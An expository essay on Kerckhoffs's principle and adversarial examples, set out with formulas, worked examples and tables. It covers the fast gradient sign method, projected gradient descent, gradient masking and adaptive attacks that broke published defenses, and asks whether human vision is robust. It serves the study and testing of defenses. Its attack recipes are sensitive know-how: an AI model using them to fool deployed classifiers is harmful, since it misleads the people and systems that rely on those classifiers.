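# Kerckhoffs's principle and the claim that human perception is robust

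## What Kerckhoffs's principle says and why it bears on human vision

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should be designed to stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable secret, the key. The rule began in nineteenth-century military cryptography, and security engineers now also apply it to other systems, including the neural networks that classify images. An attacker can make such a network name the wrong object by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. People do not seem to make the same mistakes, so researchers often describe human vision as robust. But nobody can read a brain the way an attacker with a copy of a network can read every number in it, so human vision has not been tested against the fully informed attacker that the principle assumes.

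### A rule for army ciphers

The rule comes from *La cryptographie militaire*, a January 1883 article by Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. He observed that a few people who exchange letters for a short while can use almost any trick. Commanders who correspond across a whole army for years need a stronger system, because they cannot agree on a new one whenever they like. Kerckhoffs set six requirements for such a system. The first is that the enemy must be unable to decipher the messages in practice, even if deciphering them is mathematically possible. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy and must cause no harm if it falls into enemy hands. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. The other three concern convenience in the field, such as use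 over the telegraph.

He used "secret" in the second requirement to mean the material part of the system (tables, dictionaries, mechanical devices), not the key. He was worried about capture much more than betrayal, since the enemy may seize equipment in any engagement if many people carry it into battle. He condemned the code dictionary the French army was then using on that ground alone. He also rejected an Austrian colonel's cipher grille, a metal plate with holes cut in it, because it depended on nobody else having one, even though the colonel's improvements seemed to have made it unbreakable. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they wished.

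Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave the rule its shortest form in his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, where he assumed throughout that "the enemy knows the system being used". He conceded that a real codebreaker often does not know the system, but he defended the assumption in two ways. First, ignorance of the system can count as part of the key. If the codebreaker is unsure which of three ciphers produced a message, the choice of cipher is part of what they have to find out. Three ciphers with similar numbers of keys give only about three times as many cases to try as one, which adds little security. Second, Shannon called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since an enemy will eventually find out the system.

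Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, put the principle in more practical terms in a message to the RISKS Forum (2009), a mailing list on the hazards of computing. He wrote that designers should assume their opponents know the system in detail. A former official of the US National Security Agency had told him that designers there assumed the Kremlin received serial number 1 of every new device. Bellovin also pointed out that, contrary to a common misreading, Kerckhoffs never said designers must publish everything. They may keep the design secret as an extra obstacle, as long as they don't rely on it. Such secrecy did hinder the British codebreakers who attacked the German Enigma machine, because they did not know how its keyboard connected to its rotors.

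### Design and key

The Caesar cipher shows the difference between a design and a key. The design is the instruction to move every letter of the message the same number of places along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. The key is the number of places, from 0 to 25. With the key 3, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN. An enemy who captures the instructions still doesn't know the key, and correspondents who suspect a leak can switch from 3 to 11 in a moment. Replacing the design would require retraining everyone who uses it.

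As a cipher it is hopeless. A codebreaker who knows the design writes out all 26 candidates, as Shannon noted, and picks the one that makes sense. Adding keys does not necessarily help. Suppose the key gives each letter an arbitrary substitute. There are then 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, and yet Shannon calculated that some 30 letters of intercepted English are usually enough to single out one solution, because English uses its letters so unevenly. So the second requirement is demanding. The design has to hold up against someone who has studied it, and a large number of keys does not guarantee that. At the far end, Shannon pointed out, a system with only one possible key has no secrecy at all, since the codebreaker then knows as much as the intended reader. (It is not obvious what would play the part of the key in a person.)

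Engineers call the opposite practice security through obscurity, meaning protection that lasts only while attackers do not know how the system works. Keeping passwords and keys secret does not count as obscurity. In a 2009 exchange on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, Stephen Sprunk wrote that the accepted standard for a secure system is that its owner can disclose everything except the private key and attackers still cannot get in. Bellovin agreed.

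Obscurity still has some value, because it increases the work an attacker must do, according to a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. The larger problem is that it makes a system's security harder to judge. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, argue that open analysis of ciphers has repeatedly exposed weaknesses that the inventors missed. A system that nobody has been able to analyse may or may not have such weaknesses, and the fact that it has survived attacks by people who didn't know how it worked is poor evidence either way.

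### Adversarial examples

A neural network that classifies images uses a long chain of simple arithmetic to turn pixel values into a score for each possible label. The network's parameters, often millions of numbers, determine what the arithmetic does. Engineers train the network by adjusting these parameters until the scores fit a large set of labelled pictures.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that neural networks classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found a barely visible change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Here, an adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a system misclassifies it.

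The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, correctly labels a photograph as a panda. When a faint pattern is added to the photograph, GoogLeNet labels it a gibbon, although the two pictures look the same to a person. Even when the pattern is magnified, a person sees no meaningful structure in it. The problem persists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses a panda to introduce it.

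By definition, an adversarial example must cause a mistake about the object, but the change need not be invisible, and the system need not disagree with a human. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) stress in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that neither condition is required, because either would make it impossible by definition to fool a person with an adversarial example. They assume that a small alteration doesn't change the true class, which they take from the label that people gave the clean picture.

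How small is slight? An attacker who may change a picture without limit can replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, which proves nothing. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change they allow. They measure the change with a norm, a rule that turns a whole list of pixel changes into one number, and two norms are common. If ηᵢ stands for the change to pixel value i, then

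- the maximum norm, ‖η‖∞ = max |ηᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel value;
- the Euclidean norm, ‖η‖₂ = √(Σ ηᵢ²), is the ordinary length of the change, with each pixel value as one dimension.

The choice of norm matters because alterations with the same Euclidean length can differ greatly in how visible they are. In a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 255, shifting all 10,000 pixels by 2 levels gives a Euclidean length of 200 and a maximum change of 2, and is close to invisible. Shifting one pixel by 200 levels gives the same Euclidean length but a maximum change of 200, and leaves a conspicuous dot. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the Euclidean length, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues capped the largest change. For the panda, the cap was 0.007 on GoogLeNet's own scale, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The *Technical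 Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a software package for such attacks, explains that a bigger budget makes an attack more likely to succeed and easier for a person to spot. A claim that a system is robust therefore means little unless it specifies a norm and a budget.

### What a gradient gives the attacker

The panda attack needs full access to the network. The attacker runs the photograph through it and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. Then, for every pixel, the attacker works out whether brightening it a little would raise the loss or lower it, and how steeply. That list of slopes is the gradient. Backpropagation, the procedure that engineers also use for training, yields the whole list in a single backward pass through the network. The attacker now brightens each pixel where brightening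 raises the loss and darkens each pixel where darkening does, always by the full ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the loss and ∇ₓ J the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. To make the network give a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and steps in the opposite direction to lower it.

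Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such tiny steps to the many additions inside a network. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the products. Shifting each pixel by 0.007 in the direction that increases its product adds 0.0007 to every product, so the sum grows by 7. If each pixel is instead shifted by 0.007 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.07. The two changes are the same size in both norms, but the first is a hundred times as effective, purely because the attacker knew the signs of the weights.

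Real networks are more complicated than that sum, but the experiments fit it. On pictures of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the one-step attack raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9 percent and that of a stronger network to 89.4 percent. People can easily read digits with changes of that size. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to digits that a person could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51 percent right. Changes computed to fool the classifier brought accuracy to zero, though they were only about a sixteenth as large as the noise.

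### Degrees of knowledge

In a threat model, security engineers state their assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and may change. A white-box attacker has the target's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example from access to a network of the same family as the target. A black-box attacker sees at most the system's answers.

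Black-box attackers can still succeed, because adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on a network they control, the guide network, and then uses it on the target. Szegedy and colleagues reported some of the first figures on this, again with handwritten digits. Examples computed on a small network fooled that network every time and a somewhat larger one 6.6 percent of the time. Examples computed on the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3 percent of the time. Random noise of greater size fooled neither. An engineer who had seen only the 6.6 percent figure might well have thought the larger network fairly robust, but a white-box attack on it never failed. Elsayed and colleagues cite work in which better guides improved transfer: examples that fooled five networks at once were more likely to fool a sixth.

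A white-box attack can't be used on a person, because it needs a gradient. Computing a gradient requires a formula from the pixels to the answer, with every number filled in, and no such formula exists for a living brain. Nobody has a list of the brain's connection strengths. Even the general form of the calculation is uncertain, because the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones and the eyes keep moving over the picture.

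An attacker would struggle to estimate the gradient from a person's answers alone. Brightening one pixel at a time in the picture of 100 by 100 pixels would take at least 10,000 trials for a single gradient, and one slightly brighter pixel would almost never change an answer. Elsayed and colleagues' volunteers completed between 140 and 950 trials each. The researchers instead computed their changes on artificial networks and showed the altered images to people, so the experiment was a transfer attack with a human target.

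Engineers judge a defense by how well it holds up against an attacker who knows how it works. Human vision has so far faced only attackers who know much less than that, so it is unclear whether it has earned its reputation for robustness.

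## Why machine-learning defenses are tested against attackers who know them

A defense against adversarial examples is any change to a network, its training or its input that is supposed to make such attacks fail. Researchers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle when they test these defenses, largely because so many earlier ones failed re-evaluation. Between 2017 and 2020, three re-evaluations covered 32 proposed defenses. Nearly all had looked good in their designers' own tests, but the claims of only two held up.

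### Detectors that nobody had tried to evade

By 2017 most attempts to make networks classify altered pictures correctly had failed, so several groups tried to detect altered pictures and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three attackers who knew different amounts. The least informed did not know there was a detector, and the best informed was a white-box attacker. Between them was a grey-box attacker, who knew the method and how the designers had trained it but had to compute the attack on a copy trained on different pictures.

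One detector was the original classifier, retrained with an extra label for adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5 percent of the attacks by the attacker who didn't know about it. The white-box attacker succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger than on an unprotected network (an average Euclidean length of 2.26 instead of 2.05). The grey-box attacker succeeded 98 percent of the time and needed much larger changes, 5.3 on average, but a transfer attack on a network with no detector already needed 5.1. The detector therefore added almost no protection against attackers who knew about it.

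Another detector relied on a difference between adversarial examples and ordinary digits in certain statistical components of the picture. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the outermost pixels, which are nearly always blank in these digit pictures but which existing attack programs happened to change. An attacker could avoid changing them. When Carlini and Wagner restricted their changes to the other components, the detector missed the adversarial examples. They found no such difference in colour photographs, which have no blank border.

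The revised version of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that, against a white-box attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as digits. One of the better detectors switched off parts of the network at random and checked whether the answer stayed the same. It raised the average change an attacker needed to make to digits from 2.05 to 3.68, but the attack still worked 98 percent of the time.

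### How a defense can hide the gradient

White-box attacks usually depend on the gradient, so a designer can stop them by making the gradient useless, without making the network any more robust. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named this gradient masking and warned that adversarial examples that fool a smooth version of a masked network often fool the masked network too.

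A classifier with four pixels can show how this happens. It multiplies the pixel values by the weights +1, −1, +1 and −1, adds the results, and answers "panda" if the score is above zero and "gibbon" otherwise. As a defense, the designer adds a step function g that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification, hoping to remove small alterations. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.05.

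The attacker needs to know how the score s responds to a small change in pixel i. By the chain rule, the slope is

∂s/∂xᵢ = wᵢ · g′(xᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight and g′ is the slope of the step function. But a step function is flat everywhere except at its jumps. Raising a pixel from 0.56 to 0.5601 leaves the rounded value at 0.6, so the score doesn't move. Hence g′ is zero, the whole gradient is zero, and the fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel by exactly nothing. The attack returns the original picture. If the designer stops here, the network appears to be perfectly robust.

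An attacker who knows about the rounding can see what went wrong. Rounding hardly changes a pixel, so g(x) is close to x, and the function x has slope 1. The attacker runs the picture through the real defense, including the rounding, but replaces g′ with 1 when computing the gradient. The slopes then equal the weights. To lower the score, the attacker darkens pixels 1 and 3 by 0.05 and brightens pixels 2 and 4 by the same amount.

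| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | |
| Original picture | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.53 | |
| Original, rounded | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3, panda |
| Altered picture | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.58 | |
| Altered, rounded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1, gibbon |

The adversarial example was within the budget all along. Rounding had only stopped the attacker from finding it by the usual route.

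Flat steps are one of several causes of gradient masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) applies the term to any defense that works by making the gradient too small, too noisy or wrong in direction, and adds that a designer can do this without intending or noticing it. CLEVER is a score that was supposed to put a lower limit on the change needed to fool a network, but a staircase function made the score too high. Gradient masking can therefore distort a measure of robustness even when the measure involves no attack.

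### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets that the designers had set.

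Their usual attack was stronger than the single step that fooled GoogLeNet. In projected gradient descent, the attacker takes many small steps and, after each one, trims the total change back to the budget:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)))

Here xₖ is the picture after k steps, α is the step size and Proj is the trimming step. Such a test measures robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

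One of the seven, thermometer encoding, was close to the four-pixel example. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported about 50 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, when no pixel value could change by more than 0.031 (about 8 of 256 brightness levels). Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding on the forward pass but replaced each step with a smooth ramp on the backward pass, which reduced robust accuracy to 0. They found that the substitution has to be confined to the backward pass, because using the smooth function on both passes made some attacks far weaker and others useless.

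Randomness can also mask a gradient. Another of the defenses randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was misleading for the next. Its designers dismissed an attack covering many draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws and reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8 percent to 0.

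Masking leaves traces, some of which appear in the designers' own figures. The designers of thermometer encoding also combined it with training on attacked pictures, and reported 80 percent robust accuracy under a white-box attack but 67 percent under a transfer attack from a different network. A white-box attacker can do anything that a less informed attacker can, so if the white-box attack does worse, something is wrong with the attack. With the smooth ramp, Athalye and colleagues reduced the 80 percent to 30. Other warning signs are that a single step beats many steps, that adding random noise produces adversarial examples that following the gradient did not, or that a much larger budget brings no more successes. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses this idea in a simple check, which is that a truly robust network should not lose much accuracy under a stronger attack.

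The two defenses that held were both forms of adversarial training. The designer trains the network on attacked pictures until it classifies them correctly, which amounts to solving

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the worst change δ within the budget for each training picture, and the outer part adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the damage. The better of the two networks kept 47 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 0.031 cap, and the other kept 15 percent at about half that cap. The claim survived testing, but the results were far from a solution, since an ordinary network gets about 95 percent of the unaltered pictures right.

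### What evaluators should assume

A year later, researchers who build defenses and researchers who break them jointly published rules for testing them in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). The paper takes Kerckhoffs's principle as its guide and argues that even a black-box threat model should not rely on the defense's method staying secret. It describes only white-box tests, because a network that passes them will also withstand attackers who know less.

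As with a cipher, the defender may keep a small, replaceable secret. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker who can query the system must not be able to infer the secret from its outputs. Random numbers generated anew for each image meet this condition, as long as the attacker knows how the system generates them. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

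The main demand is for an adaptive attack, one designed to break the particular defense being tested. Carlini and colleagues considered tests with other attacks to be "of very limited utility". Existing attacks, with their usual settings, are adapted to existing defenses and may well work badly against a new one. When an attack fails, evaluators should ask why and try to repair it. They should also check that accuracy drops to the level of guessing when the attacker is allowed very large changes to the input, since no classifier can withstand unlimited changes. Carlini and colleagues didn't want anyone to treat their checklist as a certificate, because they thought a worthless defense could probably satisfy every item and knew that some of the strongest defenses did not.

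Carlini and colleagues argue that testing a defense against attackers who know it matters even where there is no real enemy, partly because random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of turning up a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. Someone who searches for the failure deliberately may find it. The same arithmetic applies to people, since a lifetime of ordinary seeing is also a long run of trials that nobody chose in order to cause mistakes.

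They also extend the rule to research that compares machines with humans. They call the gap in adversarial robustness "astonishingly large", though they concede in a footnote that people who see a picture briefly appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples. They write that measuring the gap requires the same search for the maximum vulnerability as a security test. That search has been done only on machines.

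### Thirteen more, after the designers had learned

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defenses from major conferences, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and found all thirteen weaker than claimed. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

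The new attacks used only known techniques and were mostly simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The designers had applied these techniques badly. Many had reused an attack that broke some earlier defense without rethinking it for their own. Others made mistakes that happened to favour the defense. One detector had resisted an elaborate attack with four simultaneous goals. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that two versions of a standard attack, which normally perform about equally, succeeded 8.5 percent and more than 32 percent of the time. The designers' code lacked the sign operation in the formula above. Without it, the size of each step depends on the size of the gradient, which can be 0.00001 or less when the network is confident, so the attack barely changed the picture. Tramèr and colleagues then built an attack suited to the detector, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0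 without the detector flagging any of the altered pictures.

Even an attack that uses no knowledge of the defense sometimes succeeds if run properly. Carlini, in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, examined a detector for face-recognition networks whose paper a major conference had placed in the top 3 percent of submissions. He ignored the detector, attacked the underlying network, and tried again whenever the detector rejected the result. Half of the pictures got through within 25 attempts, and all of them eventually did.

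The three re-evaluations add up as follows.

| Re-evaluation | Defenses | How the evaluators chose them | Claims that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | Detectors from the first seven papers to propose them | 0 |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | One conference's defenses that claimed white-box robustness without proof | 2 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | Defenses from major conferences, each illustrating a different idea | 0 |

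Some defenses that proved less robust than claimed still had some robustness, and Tramèr and colleagues stress that some of the techniques may have merit that a better test would reveal. They also say that they did not choose the thirteen defenses based on whether their attacks had succeeded.

### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Its creators ran it on more than 50 networks, and it is the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that many networks that had seemed reliable did much worse under AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 advice as the reason for testing with AutoAttack.

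AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, not an adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues had warned that no automated tool could replace one. AutoAttack's creators tested it on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues had studied. On two of them, it succeeded only partially, while the hand-built attack succeeded completely. Tramèr and colleagues add that, for any given attack, someone can build a fragile defense that stops it. A good score on a standard test is therefore weaker evidence of robustness once designers know which attacks the test uses.

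Evaluators are still finding faults in each other's work. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier evaluations for mismatched networks, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets, and offer a benchmark that ranks the attacks themselves. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature survey, lists a re-evaluation that links the failures of diffusion-based purification, in which an image generator cleans the picture before it is classified, to incorrect gradients. Another re-evaluation it lists attributes inconsistent results for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, to masking. So a defense can suffer from masking even if it belongs to the adversarial training family, which held up in 2018.

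The pattern has also appeared outside image classification. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) is about defenses meant to stop an attacker from reconstructing a network's training data. These defenses alter the gradients that the reconstruction depends on, but researchers had kept testing them with fixed attacks. Attacks with simple adaptive changes recovered substantially more of the private data.

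The defenses that have held up have drawbacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still works in practice but is hard to apply to large networks, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and protects poorly against kinds of change that the designer did not train for. Certified defenses come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, but that size is usually smaller than the largest change that people fail to notice. The same paper finds that no defense for deployed models that handle both language and images yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

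### What a failed attack is worth as evidence

Surviving an uninformed attack is weak evidence that a system is robust, because many systems that survived such attacks were later broken. How weak depends on how often fragile systems survive. Suppose, for illustration, that robust systems always survive and that 90 percent of fragile systems survive an uninformed attack. Someone who thought a system equally likely to be robust or fragile should then raise their estimate that it is robust from 50 percent to about 53 percent if it survives. If only 5 percent of fragile systems would survive an informed attack, surviving one should raise that estimate from 50 percent to about 95 percent.

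The nine-in-ten figure does not come from the re-evaluations. Designers rarely publish a defense that failed their own tests, so nobody knows how many fragile ideas uninformed attacks eliminated early. The re-evaluations do show that 30 of 32 proposed defenses were weaker than claimed, although nearly all had favourable results in earlier tests.

The success rate of 2 in 32 is weak evidence about how robust human vision is, because engineered defenses may be a poor reference class for it. Engineers proposed all 32 defenses, mostly by modifying networks already known to be easy to fool, so the defenses were unlikely to work even before testing. Their designers also knew which attacks they would face and could adjust the defense, on purpose or by accident, until those attacks stopped working. Human vision has neither disadvantage, since it evolved over a very long time and was not tuned to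 defeat attack software.

The strength of the test depends mostly on what the attacker knows. An attack computed without knowledge of the target can miss adversarial examples, whether the target is a network whose inputs are rounded first or a person. If human vision were fragile in ways particular to the brain, an attack designed on artificial networks would probably miss those weaknesses too.

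## What is hidden from someone attacking human vision

Nobody designed the human visual system or keeps it secret. Textbooks describe its anatomy, laboratories publish their findings about it, and every attacker has one to study. Even so, an attacker who wants to compute a misleading picture for a person lacks almost everything that a white-box attacker has for a network. The word "obscurity" could refer to several different obstacles here, and Kerckhoffs's reasons for distrusting secrecy apply much better to some than to others.

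### Obstacles that can stop an attacker

| Obstacle | Example from engineering | How attackers get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret design | The keyboard wiring of the Enigma machine | They capture a machine, bribe someone or work backwards from its behaviour |
| Secret key | The number of places in a Caesar cipher | They steal the key, guess it or infer it from outputs |
| Limited access | A classifier on a guarded server that returns only labels | They break in or send a great many queries |
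| Randomness | Random resizing of each picture before classification | They average over many random draws |
| Poor understanding of an open mechanism | A flaw that nobody has noticed in published source code | They study the mechanism until they find the flaw |

Human vision has no secret design, because no one is withholding knowledge of how it works. It has no obvious key either, although differences between people could conceivably serve as one.

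Limited access is a large obstacle to attacking human vision. Aitel (2004), a security researcher arguing with the law professor Peter Swire on the Full Disclosure mailing list, pointed out that someone looking for flaws in a program has complete control of their own copy. They can run it as often as they like and "reverse state to the Big Bang" between runs. But an experimenter can't return a volunteer's brain to the state it was in before the volunteer saw a picture and try again with one pixel changed. People's answers also vary from trial to trial, volunteers tire, and ethics committees limit what experimenters may ask of them. These obstacles make an attack harder, but they don't hide anything permanently.

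Poor understanding is an obstacle to attacking human vision, though it doesn't protect neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues fooled networks whose inner workings nobody could explain, because an attacker can compute a gradient without understanding what the parameters mean. So poor understanding stops an attacker only when access is also limited. Someone who could read out a brain's connection strengths and knew how to simulate it could attack it without understanding it. If they had a model that predicted people's answers accurately enough, they wouldn't need the connection strengths. Either advance might be enough to make an attack possible, and nobody is guarding against them.

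The comparison with cryptography also fails in a more basic way. A cipher's key lets friends read what enemies can't, but when a person looks at a picture, no friend needs privileged information for vision to work. Kerckhoffs's principle is also advice to designers about what they may rely on, and human vision has no designer. Researchers can still use the principle to decide which attackers to assume when they judge how robust human vision is.

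### Kerckhoffs's reasons applied to people

The practical case for the principle is that equipment designs leak, one leak exposes every copy, and a key can be replaced.

An enemy who captures an army's code dictionary learns the system all at once. Attackers of human vision can learn from published research without spies, but that knowledge builds up gradually. Shannon's claim that enemies eventually find out the system is reasonable for cipher machines, which people carry around and lose. Nobody can say how long that would take for the brain, so assuming a fully informed attacker is more speculative for human vision than for Kerckhoffs's army.

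About eight billion people have visual systems with broadly the same design. To the extent that those systems are alike, a discovery about the design that showed how to mislead one person reliably would probably work on many others, much as the capture of one code dictionary compromised every military unit that carried a copy.

People cannot replace their visual system the way an army can change a key at will. A person who has been warned can look for longer, step closer or distrust the source, but attackers can learn about those habits too. A full disclosure of how human vision fails may be less likely than the loss of a codebook, but it would be harder to recover from.

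### Whether individual differences act as keys

Differences between people's brains might protect each person the way a secret key would, but only if they change which perturbations work on that person. An attacker who knew how human vision works in general would still not know the details of a particular person's vision. Shannon's argument that ignorance of a system can count as part of the key seems to allow counting those details as a key.

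A simple model shows how much protection to expect. Suppose that, for small changes, the chance that person i gives the wrong answer rises in proportion to gᵢ · δ. Here δ is the change to the picture and gᵢ is that person's gradient, which an attacker can't observe directly. Split the gradient into two parts,

gᵢ = s + dᵢ

where s is the average over all people and dᵢ is the person's own deviation from it. The deviations average to zero, so

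average over people of gᵢ · δ = s · δ

For a change of Euclidean length ε, the average effect is greatest when δ points along s, and it then equals ε‖s‖. The individual deviations have dropped out. If the attacker knew person i's gradient, they could point the change along gᵢ instead. When the deviation is at right angles to the shared part, the effect on that person would be

ε‖gᵢ‖ = ε√(‖s‖² + ‖dᵢ‖²)

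If the individual part is three times as long as the shared part, the tailored attack is √10, or about 3.2, times as strong as the one aimed at everybody. Individual differences therefore reduce the general attack to about a third of the tailored attack's strength, which is useful protection. They would defeat it entirely only if people had no weakness in common (s = 0).

A perturbation that works on a pool of strangers must therefore exploit what people share. If its average effect is small, then either s is small or the attacker has estimated it poorly, and people could still have large weaknesses that differ from person to person. How shared and individual weaknesses compare in real people is an empirical question, but on this model the best tailored attacks would affect people at least as much, on average, as the best attack on a pool.

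Even large differences between people's vision would make poor keys, because people can't change them any more than they can change their fingerprints. An attacker who learned how a particular person's vision fails could use that information for as long as it stayed true, possibly for life.

### Defenses that do have a key

Some machine-learning defenses have an actual key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposed one based explicitly on Kerckhoffs's principle. Its key is a random order for the pixels. The designer trains the network on pictures shuffled into that order, and the system shuffles every incoming picture the same way before classifying it. The attacker may know that the system shuffles pixels, how the network is built and which pictures it was trained on, and can see its answer to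 any picture. This is a grey-box threat model because only the order is secret.

The classifier with four pixels and the weights +1, −1, +1 and −1 shows this effect if we leave out the rounding step. An attacker who knows every weight can lower the score by 0.2 by darkening pixels 1 and 3 and brightening pixels 2 and 4, each by 0.05. But if a key the attacker doesn't know swaps pixels 1 and 2 before the weights are applied, the changes to those two pixels raise the score by 0.1, the changes to the other two lower it by 0.1, and the score stays the same.

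Taran and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits and on small grey pictures of clothing, 1,000 of each. They used the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. These are the error rates in percent, with the Carlini–Wagner attack in its Euclidean version:

| Pictures and attack | Ordinary classifier, unaltered | Ordinary classifier, attacked | Keyed classifier, unaltered | Keyed classifier, attacked |
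|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Carlini–Wagner | 1.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Digits, fast gradient sign | 1.0 | 92.1 | 1.4 | 18.0 |
| Clothing, Carlini–Wagner | 7.5 | 100.0 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Clothing, fast gradient sign | 8.6 | 60.6 | 11.2 | 27.5 |

The last two columns look impressive at first. On pictures of clothing, the strongest attack against the ordinary classifier added less than one percentage point to the keyed classifier's errors. Using a key also caused a few more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

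An attacker can't realistically guess the key, because the 784 pixels in a digit picture can be arranged in 784! orders, a number with more than 1,900 digits. But the attacker wants the gradient, and may be able to get it without the key. In the four-pixel case, someone who can see the score can brighten one pixel at a time and note whether the score rises or falls. Four trials reveal the signs for all four pixels, with the effect of the swap already included. For a digit, 784 altered pictures would give a rough gradient if the system returned scores. If it returned only labels, the attacker would need more pictures. Taran and colleagues assume the attacker can see the system's answers to chosen pictures, but both attacks they ran rely on gradients computed on a network. They left attacks that work without gradients for future work.

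The attacker also has the training data and the network's architecture, and could train several networks on other shuffles to guide the attack. Its success would depend on how much the shuffle changes what a network learns. The experiments used convolutional networks, which compute from small patches of neighbouring pixels, so shuffling forces them to rely on different features. A network whose architecture ignores which pixels are neighbours would learn an equivalent classifier from the shuffled pictures, and the key would then give no protection against transfer, however many possible keys there were. Likewise, individual differences between people would protect against transfer only if they changed which features people's vision relies on.

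The defense also relies on limited access. Taran and colleagues concede that an attacker who saw the shuffled picture could easily discover the key, or could replace the shuffling step with a trained approximation and attack as usual. They therefore assume the system runs on a protected server or a special chip. Their results are good evidence that the key stops attacks computed without regard to it. But defenses with similar results have often failed against adaptive attacks, so these results are weak evidence about an attacker who uses everything the threat model allows.

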